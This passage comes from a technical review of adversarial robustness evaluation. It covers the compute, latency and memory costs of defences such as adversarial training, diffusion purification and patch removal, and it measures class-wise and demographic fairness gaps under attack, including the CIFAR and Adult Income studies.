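2. Every attack they tried, in order, including the failures, and the worst-case accuracy after each.
3. The results of the checks for gradient masking.
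4. For random defences, the number of purifications or other random runs per image, how often each image fooled the model, and the rule for combining the answers.
5. The hours and computation they used, and any connection between the evaluators and the developers. For an automated attacker, this includes the exact language model, its instructions, the number of attempts and the cost.
6. Their reason for stopping, and any promising attacks they did not have time to try.

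## Measuring what a defence costs to train and run

A defence can only protect a system if it runs within that system's time and memory limits. If the door camera has half a second to recognise an employee, a purifier that takes four seconds per image would be useless, however accurate it is under attack.

Leaving out computation also makes comparisons misleading. For example, the majority vote that improved DiffPure's accuracy needs ten times the computation when it uses ten copies. If developers compared a new ten-copy defence with a rival that purifies each image once, readers might credit the new defence with a gain that the rival could have matched by running ten times.

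### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | Number of graphics processors (GPUs) multiplied by how long they run | Estimating the price of training or use |
| Forward and backward passes | Runs through a network to get an answer or a gradient | Comparing methods across different hardware |
| Peak memory | The most memory in use at any moment | Checking whether the defence fits on a device |
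| Latency | Time from the arrival of one input to the answer | Systems that must respond quickly |
| Throughput | Inputs processed per second at full load | Processing large collections |
| Energy | Average power multiplied by time | Battery life and electricity bills |

Passes through different networks take different amounts of computation, so evaluators should count passes separately for each network. They can also convert these counts to floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications involved.

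The set-up with the highest throughput may not have the lowest latency. If a GPU processes 32 images together in 320 ms, its throughput is 100 images per second, but every image takes 320 ms. If it processes them one at a time in 20 ms each, throughput falls to 50 images per second, but each image takes only 20 ms. Processing images together is better for a photo archive, while processing them one at a time is better for a door camera. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a certified defence against patches, reports the median latency over 2,000 images processed one at a time, which is the right measure for a camera.

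The median can still be low when some images take much longer to process. If 94 of 100 images take 50 ms and the other six take 2 seconds, the median is 50 ms and the mean is 167 ms, but the 95th percentile is 2 seconds. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot-arm defence whose running time varies in this way. It searches the camera image for patches at fixed intervals and makes only quick checks in between. The mean time per control step rose from 265 ms without the defence to 549 ms with it, so steps with a full search must average more than 549 ms. Someone deciding whether the arm can react in time needs the 95th percentile as well as the mean.

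A defence's running time is easy to measure wrongly. A GPU works through a queue of instructions while the main program continues, so a timer that stops before the GPU has finished gives a time that is far too short. The first few runs are usually slow because the software is still loading, so evaluators should discard them. They should also time the whole system, including the classifier and any resizing of the image.

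### Training once and running a million times

Developers pay for training once, but users pay for a slower model every time they run it. If training takes C_train and each query takes c, the total for n queries is

$$C(n)=C_{\text{train}}+n\,c$$

Suppose a defence raises the time per query from 20 ms to 200 ms, and the GPU handles one query at a time. A million queries then take 55.6 GPU-hours instead of 5.6. If the GPU draws 300 watts on average, the extra 50 hours use 15 kilowatt-hours.

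By comparison, adversarial training appears to need little compute. The slowest version in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests took 7,027 seconds, or just under two hours, and adversarial training normally doesn't slow the network in use. The defence that adds 180 ms per query would use the same amount of extra GPU time after about 39,000 queries, which a camera checking five frames per second would reach in a little over two hours. Adversarial training could need more compute than that defence for a very large model that developers retrain often and seldom use.

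Some defences also need time to set up when the system starts. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and triggers later. It takes 200 to 250 ms to initialise and then 11 to 27 ms per image, while an earlier method takes 1.4 to 1.6 seconds per image. Evaluators should list set-up time separately, because averaging it into a short test would make the new defence look slower than it is in long use.

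### Do timings mean anything on different hardware?

One objection to publishing times is that they go out of date with the next GPU and depend on how well the code is written. Zhu and colleagues, for example, cut one step of the patch defence PAD from 8.278 seconds to 0.076 seconds by processing its inputs in batches, without changing the outputs. A ranking based on the original code would have reflected programming effort as much as the method.

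Two studies also report very different running times for the same patch defences. Zheng and colleagues measured 44 ms per image for a defence called SAC and 12.2 seconds for DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) reports 1.58 seconds for SAC and 7.98 seconds for DIFFender. DIFFender takes about 280 times as long as SAC in the first study but about five times as long in the second. The second study also reports 0.92 seconds for JPEG compression, which normally takes a few milliseconds, so its times may include a fixed delay unrelated to the defences.

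Counting passes or steps avoids these problems, but it can't replace measuring time. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) timed several diffusion purifiers on an H100, a data-centre GPU. A purifier by Lee and Kim used twice as many denoising steps as DiffPure but took nearly four times as long (15.88 seconds for 200 steps, compared with 4.13 seconds for 100).

A benchmark should therefore publish the counts and the measured times, along with the hardware, software versions and batch size. It should also time the undefended model on the same machine and report the ratio of defence time to model time. *PatchBlock* (2026) tested a patch defence on a laptop and two small Jetson computers for embedded devices, and on all three the defence took two to four times as long as the model it protected. The ratio was therefore a useful guide to an untested device, although it would be smaller for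 a slower model if the defence's running time stayed the same.

### What faster adversarial training gives up

Pan and Yao measured training time and peak memory for 21 methods under the same training recipe. A reader can find the Pareto-optimal methods for training time and AutoAttack accuracy by sorting them from fastest to slowest and keeping each one that is more accurate than every faster method.

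On CIFAR-10, the fastest method to train is FGSM-RS-CS, which reaches 48.64% accuracy after 1,824 seconds. The next eight fastest are all less accurate. FGSM-UAP and then LIET take longer still, but each is more accurate than every faster method. The next four are slower than LIET without being more accurate, while NuAT is slower but more accurate. The slowest method that is more accurate than all faster ones is PGD adversarial training with averaged weights (PGD-AT-WA).

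| Pareto-optimal method on CIFAR-10 | Training time | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 s | 48.64% | 80.54% | 26.20% |
| FGSM-UAP | 2,552 s | 49.44% | 80.61% | 25.84% |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 49.99% | 80.68% | 26.64% |
| NuAT | 2,937 s | 50.10% | 80.98% | 14.41% |
| PGD-AT-WA | 7,027 s | 50.49% | 82.36% | 26.90% |

PGD-AT-WA takes 2.7 times as long to train as LIET and gains only half a point of robust accuracy, but it also has higher clean accuracy. The difference is 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and more than seven on CIFAR-100, where PGD-AT-WA classifies 57.62% of unaltered images correctly and LIET 50.47%. A chart of training time against robust accuracy would not show this difference in clean accuracy.

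FGSM-RS-CS, LIET and PGD-AT-WA are the clearest choices of the five defences on the list, and the other two are less certain. NuAT's lead over LIET could be due to chance, and its CIFAR-100 result is far below the others. FGSM-UAP is on the list because it trained 53 seconds, or 2%, faster than LIET. Timings in this benchmark seem to vary by more than that, since LIET took 10% less time on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number and size of images. Pan and Yao give standard deviations for accuracy but not for time, and do not name the GPU.

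On Tiny-ImageNet, plain FGSM training is one of six Pareto-optimal methods, with 14.87% accuracy, because it finished in 8,109 seconds and no other method was faster. N-FGSM took 54 seconds longer and reached 18.79%. A method can therefore be Pareto-optimal because of an advantage too small to matter to anyone choosing a defence.

LIET did best on this dataset. The difference between its 19.88% accuracy and PGD-AT-WA's 19.77% could be due to chance, but LIET took 40% as long to train.

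#### Memory as a limit

On CIFAR-10, every method needed less than 4 GB, so memory would rarely affect which one to choose. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI reached 19.55% accuracy but needed 18.57 GB, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET. FGSM-PGI would not fit on a 16 GB GPU with these settings. It starts each attack from gradients saved earlier in training, and it probably needs more memory on Tiny-ImageNet because it has to store them for more and larger images.

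Adding memory as a third measure extends the Pareto-optimal list from six methods to nine, partly because PGD-AT-WA uses 0.05 GB less than LIET. FGSM-PGI stays on the list. It is more useful to set a memory limit, remove every method that exceeds it, and compare the rest on time and accuracy. With a limit of 16 GB, five of the original six remain.

The training total should also include failed runs and the computation used to choose settings. If a method collapses with probability p in each run, a developer needs 1/(1 − p) runs on average to get a usable model. A method that takes 2,600 seconds per run but collapses in half of them therefore needs about 5,200 seconds per usable model.

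### How much of a record is computation?

Leading models on RobustBench take far more compute to train than anything in the FastAT Benchmark. The top CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how to use large amounts of compute. They looked for the best combination of network size and amount of training data at each computing budget.

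They considered 1,000 budgets measured in FLOPs and found the lowest loss at each one. They left out any budget at which a smaller one had already reached a lower loss, because gaps in their experiments could produce such results. They then fitted power laws to the best network size N* and dataset size D* at the remaining budgets C:

$$N^*\propto C^{a},\qquad D^*\propto C^{b}$$

Taking logarithms turns each power law into a straight line, so ordinary regression can estimate the exponents a and b. If a were 0.5, a developer with four times the budget should use a network twice as large. The fits were similar with a different set of high-quality synthetic images.

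Curves like these help show whether a new defence lowers the loss through a better method or through more computation. A lower loss at the same number of FLOPs means the method is better, but a defence that uses ten times the computation to get there may only be further along the existing curve.

The 2024 model still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. Pan and Yao studied training that uses less computation. Their best CIFAR-10 result is 23 points below the record, but the two models also differ in network and data, so the gap does not measure the effect of computation alone.

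### How long purification takes

Diffusion purifiers can avoid retraining the classifier, but they add computation to every query. Nguyen and colleagues timed four versions on ImageNet images, each on a single H100. The last column is the time per image multiplied by a million.

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Time per image | GPU-hours for a million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADD, the researchers' own | 29 | 1.08 s | 300 |
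| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 s | 1,147 |
| Lee and Kim, one purification | 200 | 15.88 s | 4,411 |
| Lee and Kim, eight purifications | 620 | 46.98 s | 13,050 |

The paper describes NADD as 47 times faster than the previous best method, although its own timings give a factor of about 43. NADD is less than four times faster than DiffPure and still too slow for the door camera's half-second limit. *DBLP* (2025) reports that a purifier trained to need fewer steps takes 0.2 seconds per image, which would meet that limit. Both figures come from the developers, and outside teams still need to check how accurate these faster purifiers are under adaptive attack.

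DiffPure's speed depends on its settings as well as the GPU. In *DRIFT* (2025), it took 5.52, 11.06 and 17.07 seconds per image at three increasing noise levels, and used about 7 GB of memory. The paper reports 0.4 ms and 0.03 GB for its own defence, which would make that defence about 14,000 times faster than DiffPure's fastest setting. But the classifier in this test, ResNet-50, has about 25 million parameters, which take up roughly 0.1 GB at the usual precision. The 0.03 GB therefore cannot include the classifier, and the 0.4 ms may not either. The defence could still add little time, but a user would have to wait for the classifier as well.

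*Keep It Real* (2025) reports the classifier's time separately from the defence's. On an RTX 3090, an older consumer GPU, classifying 100 images took 0.5 seconds. A defence called CRDR, which compresses and reconstructs each image, added 1.5 seconds, making the system four times slower. Lee and Kim's purifier needed more than an hour for the same 100 images, over 7,200 times as long as the classifier. Against a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255, accuracy was 35.88% with CRDR and 42.15% with the purifier. The purifier's six-point advantage might justify the wait in a laboratory that checks a few images a day, if it held up against stronger attacks.

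Slow defences also take a long time to test. AutoAttack can need about 5,000 forward passes for a single image. At 4.13 seconds per pass, that would take 5.7 hours per image, or 239 days for 1,000 images on one GPU, before counting any backward passes. Larger batches would reduce the time, but evaluators would still have a strong reason to use fewer images or weaker attacks. An attacker may need only one image to fool the system, so a defence that is too slow to test properly can still be attacked.

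### How long patch removal takes

Defences against patches usually look for a suspicious area of the image and cover or repair it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues timed nine of these defences in the same benchmark.

| Defence | Average precision under attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60.88 | 44 ms |
| Adyolo | 63.12 | 62 ms |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 71 ms |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 417 ms |
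| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 459 ms |
| LGS | 71.58 | 832 ms |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 3.4 s |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 12.2 s |
| PAD | 76.12 | 32.1 s |

Only the first three are Pareto-optimal. NutNet has the highest precision and is about 450 times faster than PAD, so in this test more computation did not give better protection. A car at 50 km/h travels one metre in the time NutNet needs for an image, and almost 450 metres in the time PAD needs. Even NutNet is too slow to finish each frame from a 30-frames-per-second camera before the next arrives, which would require processing a frame in 33 ms.

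Batching made PAD faster, so its running time depends partly on how it is implemented. But even with the faster version, the robot in Zhu and colleagues' test took a mean of 2.4 seconds per control step, more than four times as long as with RECLAIM. The robot also completed fewer tasks under attack with PAD (40.83%) than with RECLAIM (52.92%).

How much a defence slows a system can vary greatly with its settings. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested a filter that separates an image into coarse and fine detail. The simple version slowed a detector by 3.6% and raised its average precision under one patch attack by 23.45 points. Combining four levels of detail added another 9.09 points but made the system 2.5 times slower. Because the paper reported both versions, not just the most robust one, readers can see that the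 simple version gives most of the benefit with little slowdown.

Certified patch defences allow a similar choice. *PatchCleanser* (2021) classifies copies of an image with different areas masked, and using more masks takes longer. Its efficient setting took 78.8 ms per image, while earlier certified defences that needed one pass took 12 to 44 ms but were less accurate. *PatchCURE* (2023) let developers give up some certified accuracy for higher throughput. A benchmark should test such defences at several settings and plot the results as a curve.

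### Papers that leave out the cost

Many papers don't give readers enough information to compare the computing costs of defences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences and found that only about 5% reported execution time. The share may differ for defences against adversarial examples, which are a separate field, but developers in both fields face the same limits on time and memory.

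The reviewers also compared 15 defences themselves and found problems that this omission can hide from a developer who reads only accuracy results on small datasets. Three defences, including PDB, did not finish within ten hours in some tests. PDB was among the best on two smaller datasets but failed completely on ImageNet. Some runs needed more than 300 GB of memory and crashed.

When there was no backdoor to find, some defences ran faster and others ran slower, possibly because the slower ones kept checking when they found nothing unusual. A benchmark should therefore time each defence on both clean and attacked inputs. An attacker might also send inputs that trigger the slowest checks to delay the system.

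The comparison's 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computation, an average of about an hour and a half each. That total leaves out two defences and every run that timed out, so the full computing time was higher. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results so that researchers do not have to repeat all these experiments for every new paper.

Industrial systems have some of the tightest limits on time and computing resources, but researchers rarely measure how much of either defences use there either. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, reviewed 50 studies of attacks and defences for networked sensors and controllers in settings such as factories and power grids. Most of the studies gave no latency, memory or energy figures for realistic devices. One attack detector reached about 97% accuracy but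 took 20 to 21 seconds to make its predictions, so the reviewers considered it better suited to offline analysis.

The review also found that the most robust types of defence tended to need the most computation. This pattern is uncertain because the studies used different attacks and papers on more demanding defences were more likely to report overhead. Papers on adversarial training rarely measured the computation needed to run the model, so readers have to assume that it is unchanged.

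Alsaidlani and colleagues want every study to report overhead on a representative small device, alongside attack success, accuracy loss and false alarms. Abad and colleagues ask for execution time with and without the defence on identical hardware. Benchmark organisers could meet both requests by timing every entry themselves on one server and one small device. If a defence exceeds the time or memory limit, they should list it as "did not finish" and state the limit, because omitting it would hide the result a buyer most needs.

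## Measuring gaps between classes and between groups of people

Papers on defences use "fairness" to refer to either gaps between output classes or gaps between groups of people. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. For example, a model that predicts income can be equally accurate on both income classes while making far more mistakes about women than about men.

### Why an average is not enough

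In a 2025 comparison covered below, a network with PGD adversarial training had 46.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 16.80% on its weakest class. An attacker who can choose which pictures to alter would pick that class and get a wrong answer 83% of the time, compared with 54% across all classes. For an attacker with a fixed target, such as a stop sign, only the robust accuracy for stop signs matters, so the average is the wrong figure for either attacker.

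Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) make the same point about traffic signs in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. They also argue that a face-identification system trained for robustness might protect some ethnic communities less than others. With the door camera, employees in a poorly protected group would be easier to impersonate or lock out.

Some class gaps do little harm. If a photo archive labels an altered cat as a dog, few people will care, so a buyer may reasonably accept a low score for cats. But the buyer can only decide that if evaluators publish the score for every class.

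A model can be equally accurate on unaltered inputs from different classes or groups and still be easier to fool on some of them. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives a simple example with three classes that a model classifies about equally well. One class lies much closer to the boundary where the model's answer changes, so smaller changes are enough to fool the model on that class. Evaluators therefore have to test every class and group with equally strong attacks.

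### How adversarial training widens class gaps

Xu and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and the same network with PGD adversarial training, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
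| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

Adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy between automobiles and cats from 9.5 to 28.7 points. Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robust accuracy. The ordinary network had no gap in robust accuracy, but only because the attack succeeded on every image.

The researchers explain this with two classes of points, one tightly clustered and one spread out. The spread-out class is harder because more of its points lie close to the other class. Their argument also works in one dimension. Suppose the easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the hard class is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model puts a threshold between them. An attacker can move any point by 1.

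| | Threshold | Clean error, easy class | Clean error, hard class | Error under attack, easy class | Error under attack, hard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial training | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

The attacker moves every point towards the other class, so adversarial training places the threshold as if the two centres were at −1 and 1. With the centres closer together, the threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies fewer points from the compact class and more from the spread-out one. The average error under attack falls from 25.3% to 23.0%, while the gap between the classes grows from almost nothing to 24 points. The training still works as intended, because its only aim is to minimise the average error.

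*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across datasets, network designs and training schedules, and concluded that adversarial training seems to widen them. It attributed the gaps partly to classes that look alike. Giving weak classes more weight during training lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

### Three measures of a class gap

The simplest measure is worst-class robust accuracy, the lowest robust accuracy of any class. On datasets with many classes, researchers often use worst-10% accuracy, the average over the lowest-scoring tenth of the classes, which is ten classes for CIFAR-100.

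Normalised standard deviation (NSD) uses every class. If r₁ to r_K are the robust accuracies of K classes and r̄ is their mean,

$$\text{NSD}=\frac{1}{\bar r}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

A lower NSD means smaller differences relative to the mean. Three invented models with five classes show how it can mislead.

| Model | Robust accuracy by class | Mean | Worst class | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
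| A | 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 | 50% | 40% | 0.14 |
| B | 60, 60, 60, 50, 20 | 50% | 20% | 0.31 |
| C | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Models A and B have the same mean, so they would tie in an ordinary ranking, but A scores better on both fairness measures. Model C has a perfect NSD even though all its classes are less robust than A's weakest class. Reports should therefore always give the mean and the worst-class result alongside NSD.

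### Recent results for classes

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares defences on all these measures. Its own method, ABSLD, trains a small network to match the probabilities that a larger robust network gives for each image. For classes on which the small network performs badly, ABSLD concentrates these probabilities more on one class, which strengthens the training on those classes. For the other classes, it spreads the probabilities out.

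The table gives some of their AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RSLAD is the imitation method that they built ABSLD on, FRL is Xu and colleagues' method for reducing class gaps, and WAT trains directly for the worst class.

| Method | Average robust accuracy | Worst class | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 46.44% | 16.80% | 0.385 |
| RSLAD | 51.25% | 25.50% | 0.304 |
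| FRL | 46.54% | 28.10% | 0.280 |
| WAT | 45.97% | 29.50% | 0.276 |
| ABSLD | 50.25% | 31.00% | 0.256 |
| ABSLD with class weights and budgets | 49.17% | 35.00% | 0.232 |

The last version also gives weak classes more weight and a larger perturbation budget during training. Its worst-class accuracy is more than double that of PGD adversarial training, and its average accuracy is also higher. Compared with RSLAD, which has the highest average accuracy of these methods, it is 9.5 points more accurate on the worst class and about two points less accurate on average.

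Narrowing the gap between classes doesn't always lower average robust accuracy. In a simpler experiment, Zhao and colleagues used PGD adversarial training but changed the labels to give the correct class 80% instead of 100%, dividing the rest among the other classes. They then raised the 80% to 95% for hard classes and cut it to 65% for easy ones. Accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the two hardest classes, and the average rose from 52.12% to 52.36%.

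Robust accuracy is much lower on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, ABSLD averaged 25.39% robust accuracy but only 5.60% on the weakest tenth of the classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 17.70% and 2.30%. ABSLD did better than PGD adversarial training, which scored 2.30% on the weakest tenth of CIFAR-100 classes, but an attacker using images from those classes would succeed almost every time against either method.

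### Sampling error

Scores for single classes rest on few images, so they are much less certain than the average. For a class with robust accuracy p and n test images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 25% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error for a single class is ±2.7 points on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class. It is ±8.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 per class, and ±12 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 50. A Tiny-ImageNet class with a measured robust accuracy of 25% could easily have a true robust accuracy of 15% or 35%.

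The lowest score also tends to understate the worst class's true robust accuracy, because evaluators pick whichever class measured lowest, and that is often a class that happened to get harder test images. If every class had a true robust accuracy of exactly 25%, so that there was no gap, the lowest measured score would still be well below 25% on average.

| Number of classes | Test images per class | Average lowest score |
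|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 22.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 100 | About 15% |
| 200 | 50 | About 10% |

In the third row, the highest score would also be too high by a similar amount, so the evaluators would report a class gap of about 22 points that does not exist. The worst-10% measure is steadier because it averages ten classes, but evaluators still choose those classes for their low scores, so in the same example it would be about seven points too low.

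The lowest class score on a test set tends to be below the worst class's true accuracy. One remedy is to split the test images in half, use the first half to find the worst class, and measure that class on the second half. The second score does not have this bias for the chosen class, but that class may not be the true worst, so on average the score is too high as an estimate of the worst class's accuracy. Publishing it with the ordinary lowest score gives readers one estimate that tends to be too low and one that tends to be too high.

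Sampling error also limits the conclusions we can draw from the CIFAR-10 table. ABSLD leads WAT by 1.5 points on the worst class, but the margin of error for a difference between two such scores is about four points. Both models were tested on the same images, so comparing them image by image would be more precise, which is another reason to publish per-image results. ABSLD's 14-point lead over PGD adversarial training is far too large to be due to the choice of test images.

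For every method, Zhao and colleagues also kept the version of the network with the highest mean of average and worst-class robust accuracy. This goal is sensible, but worst-class accuracy fluctuates during training, so a benchmark should choose the version using separate images, as the FastAT Benchmark does.

Photographs of people need even more care because several pictures of one person are not independent. If 40 employees in an age group each contribute 25 photographs, the group has 1,000 images but only 40 faces. With a correlation of 0.2 between the results for photographs of the same person, those 1,000 images provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the margin of error at 25% accuracy grows from 2.7 to 6.5 points. Recruiting more people reduces this margin far more than taking more pictures of each person.

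### GF-Score: class gaps without an attack

Running AutoAttack on enough images of every class takes a long time. GF-Score, which Shah and colleagues published in April 2026, avoids attacks altogether. It splits an earlier measure by class: GREAT Score, from Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*. For an image x with correct class y, where p_k is the probability the model gives class k, the score is

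$$g(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\max\Big\{\,p_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x),\ 0\Big\}$$

If a model gives a photograph 88% for "cat" and 12% for "dog", the score is 1.25 times the difference of 0.76, or about 0.95. Li and colleagues present this as a certificate that no change with an ℓ2 size below 0.95 should alter the answer. They average the score over images from a generative model. Shah and colleagues average it within each class, then report the lowest class score, the difference between the highest and lowest, and a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Scoring each image takes one forward pass, and Li and colleagues found this 800 to 2,000 times as fast as AutoAttack.

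The certificate is doubtful because a valid lower bound could not depend on the scale of a model's logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of the model's predictions, so the smallest input change that causes an error stays the same, but the score in the example would rise from 0.95 to 1.25.

The difficulty is that the proof requires a further assumption about the generator and the classifier. Li and colleagues use a theorem that limits how fast a function averaged over Gaussian noise can change. In their method, the noise is the random input from which the generator makes an image, whereas an attacker changes the pixels of the finished image. The further assumption is needed to connect the two. In a check on 20 images with one model, the score was smaller than the change a real attack needed, as a certificate requires. However, Li and colleagues left out models with zero robust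 accuracy, which would have been a harder test because such models are often very confident.

Two CIFAR-10 models show the practical effect. Augustin2020 and Wu2020 are about equally robust, with 72.91% and 73.66% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench. But Augustin2020's average score is 0.488 and Wu2020's is 0.105, probably because Wu2020 gives less confident probabilities. Wu2020 has the smallest gap between its best and worst class of the 17 models, at 0.111 compared with 0.435 for Augustin2020. However, its scores are less equal than Augustin2020's when measured by the Gini coefficient, which divides by the average (0.194 against 0.142).

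This also weakens one of Shah and colleagues' main findings, that more robust models have larger class gaps. The difference between the best and worst class tends to grow when all the scores rise. The five models with the highest average scores also have the five most equal sets of class scores, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

Even if the certificate were sound, the scores would depend on other assumptions. The generated images have to resemble real ones in every class, since odd-looking cats would lower the score for "cat". Shah and colleagues scale the probabilities so that the ranking agrees as closely as possible with clean accuracy. This works only if models with higher clean accuracy are also more robust, and an undefended model is an exception. The theory covers ℓ2 changes, but the five ImageNet models they tested were built to resist ℓ∞ changes.

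Shah and colleagues give error limits. With 1,000 images for each of ten classes, there is a 95% probability that all ten class scores are within 0.069 of their true values and that the measured gap between the best and worst classes is within 0.137 of the true gap. For three of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the measured gap is smaller than 0.137. With ImageNet's 50 test images per class, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.41 for each class score.

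GF-Score is still useful for choosing which classes to test with a longer attack. In each of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the weakest class was either "cat" or "dog", and cats also had little protection against Xu and colleagues' attack. Evaluators should publish the class gap measured by the attack, rather than the gap in GF-Scores.

### Two measures for groups of people

Demographic parity compares how often a model gives each group the favourable answer. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who should get that answer. For a prediction Ŷ, a true outcome Y and a group A, where 1 is the favourable value,

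$$\text{demographic parity gap}=\Pr(\hat Y{=}1\mid A{=}a)-\Pr(\hat Y{=}1\mid A{=}b)$$

$$\text{equal opportunity gap}=\Pr(\hat Y{=}1\mid Y{=}1,A{=}a)-\Pr(\hat Y{=}1\mid Y{=}1,A{=}b)$$

The probabilities in the second line are true-positive rates. When groups differ widely in the true outcome, closing one gap can open the other. For example, if 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have high incomes, a model that predicts high income perfectly selects 30 men and 10 women. Its demographic parity gap is 20 points and its equal opportunity gap is zero. A developer could reach demographic parity by making the model select 20 of each. At best, it would then find 20 of the 30 high-earning men (67%) and all 10 high-earning women, an equal opportunity gap of 33 points in favour of women.

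The right measure depends on the task. Demographic parity makes little sense for the door camera, which should admit only enrolled employees. Its evaluators should compare across groups how often it rejects genuine employees and how often attackers successfully impersonate them.

Robust accuracy can also be compared between groups of people. Li and colleagues generated 500 faces for each of four groups and tested six online services that classify faces by gender. All six had lower scores for people with glasses. To check this with an actual attack, the researchers ran Square Attack on one of the systems, DeepFace. Its accuracy under attack was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for faces without, and 72.6% for young faces and 84.4% for old ones. The faces were synthetic, and another classifier supplied the "correct" genders, so some of the difference may come from wrong labels.

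### The Adult Income study

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured both gaps under attack. They used the 45,222 people with complete data in Adult Income, a standard set of census records. Their models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They used each person's recorded sex (male or female) to measure and control the gaps, but did not give it to the models as an input.

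The attacker could change six numeric columns, including age, working hours and capital gains, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. If ages have a standard deviation of 13 years, the attacker could change an age by up to about four years. The attacker could not change columns such as occupation.

Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with 64 hidden units in three ways: ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, and PGD adversarial training with a parity budget. The budget limits the difference between the model's average predicted probabilities for men and women. Each result is a mean over three seeds, each with a different split into training and test data. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. Positive gaps favour men.

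| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, clean | Parity gap, attacked | Opportunity gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.45% | 64.12% | 18.95 | 23.85 | 13.98 |
| Logistic, PGD | 74.02% | 71.88% | 18.48 | 19.18 | 16.06 |
| Logistic, PGD with parity budget | 69.14% | 67.30% | 9.13 | 9.17 | −2.74 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.27% | 62.75% | 18.64 | 24.22 | 6.42 |
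| Network, PGD | 77.53% | 74.20% | 18.30 | 18.89 | 9.87 |
| Network, PGD with parity budget | 74.32% | 71.09% | 10.04 | 9.59 | −9.79 |

#### What robust training changed

The attack made the ordinary models less accurate and widened their demographic parity gap, by 4.91 points for the logistic regression and 5.58 for the network. After PGD training, the same attack widened the gap by only 0.70 and 0.58 points respectively, which is 85.7% and 89.5% less. But PGD training left the gap on clean data almost unchanged, at about 18 points.

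On clean data, PGD training lowered the logistic regression's true-positive rate from 61.62% to 57.55% for high-earning men and from 49.41% to 40.22% for high-earning women. The drop was more than twice as large for women, although the demographic parity gap hardly changed.

Attack success rates show the opposite pattern. Among people whom the ordinary logistic regression had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 18.85% of men and 6.31% of women. PGD training cut these rates to 3.33% and 0.69%. The difference between men and women shrank from about 12.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio of the men's rate to the women's rose from about three to almost five. Reporting only the difference would therefore suggest that PGD training made the gap smaller, while reporting only the ratio would suggest that it made the gap larger.

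#### What the parity budget changed

The parity budget cut the demographic parity gap under attack by 52.2% for the logistic regression and 49.2% for the network, compared with PGD training alone. Balanced accuracy under attack fell by 4.59 and 3.11 points, but was still higher than with ordinary training. On clean data, accuracy was 7.3 and 4.0 points lower than with ordinary training.

The budget also reversed which sex had the higher true-positive rate. The equal opportunity gap is the men's rate minus the women's. For the logistic regression, the gap was 17.32 points on clean data. The men's rate fell by 15.75 points and the women's rose by 4.54, so the gap became 17.32 − 15.75 − 4.54 = −2.97 points, a small gap in favour of women. For the network, the gap went from 8.74 to −8.70 points.

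Rivas and Frank prove more generally that, even with perfect demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap can take any value from −100 to 100 points. Their figures imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, so the example of the 30 men and 10 women is close to the real case.

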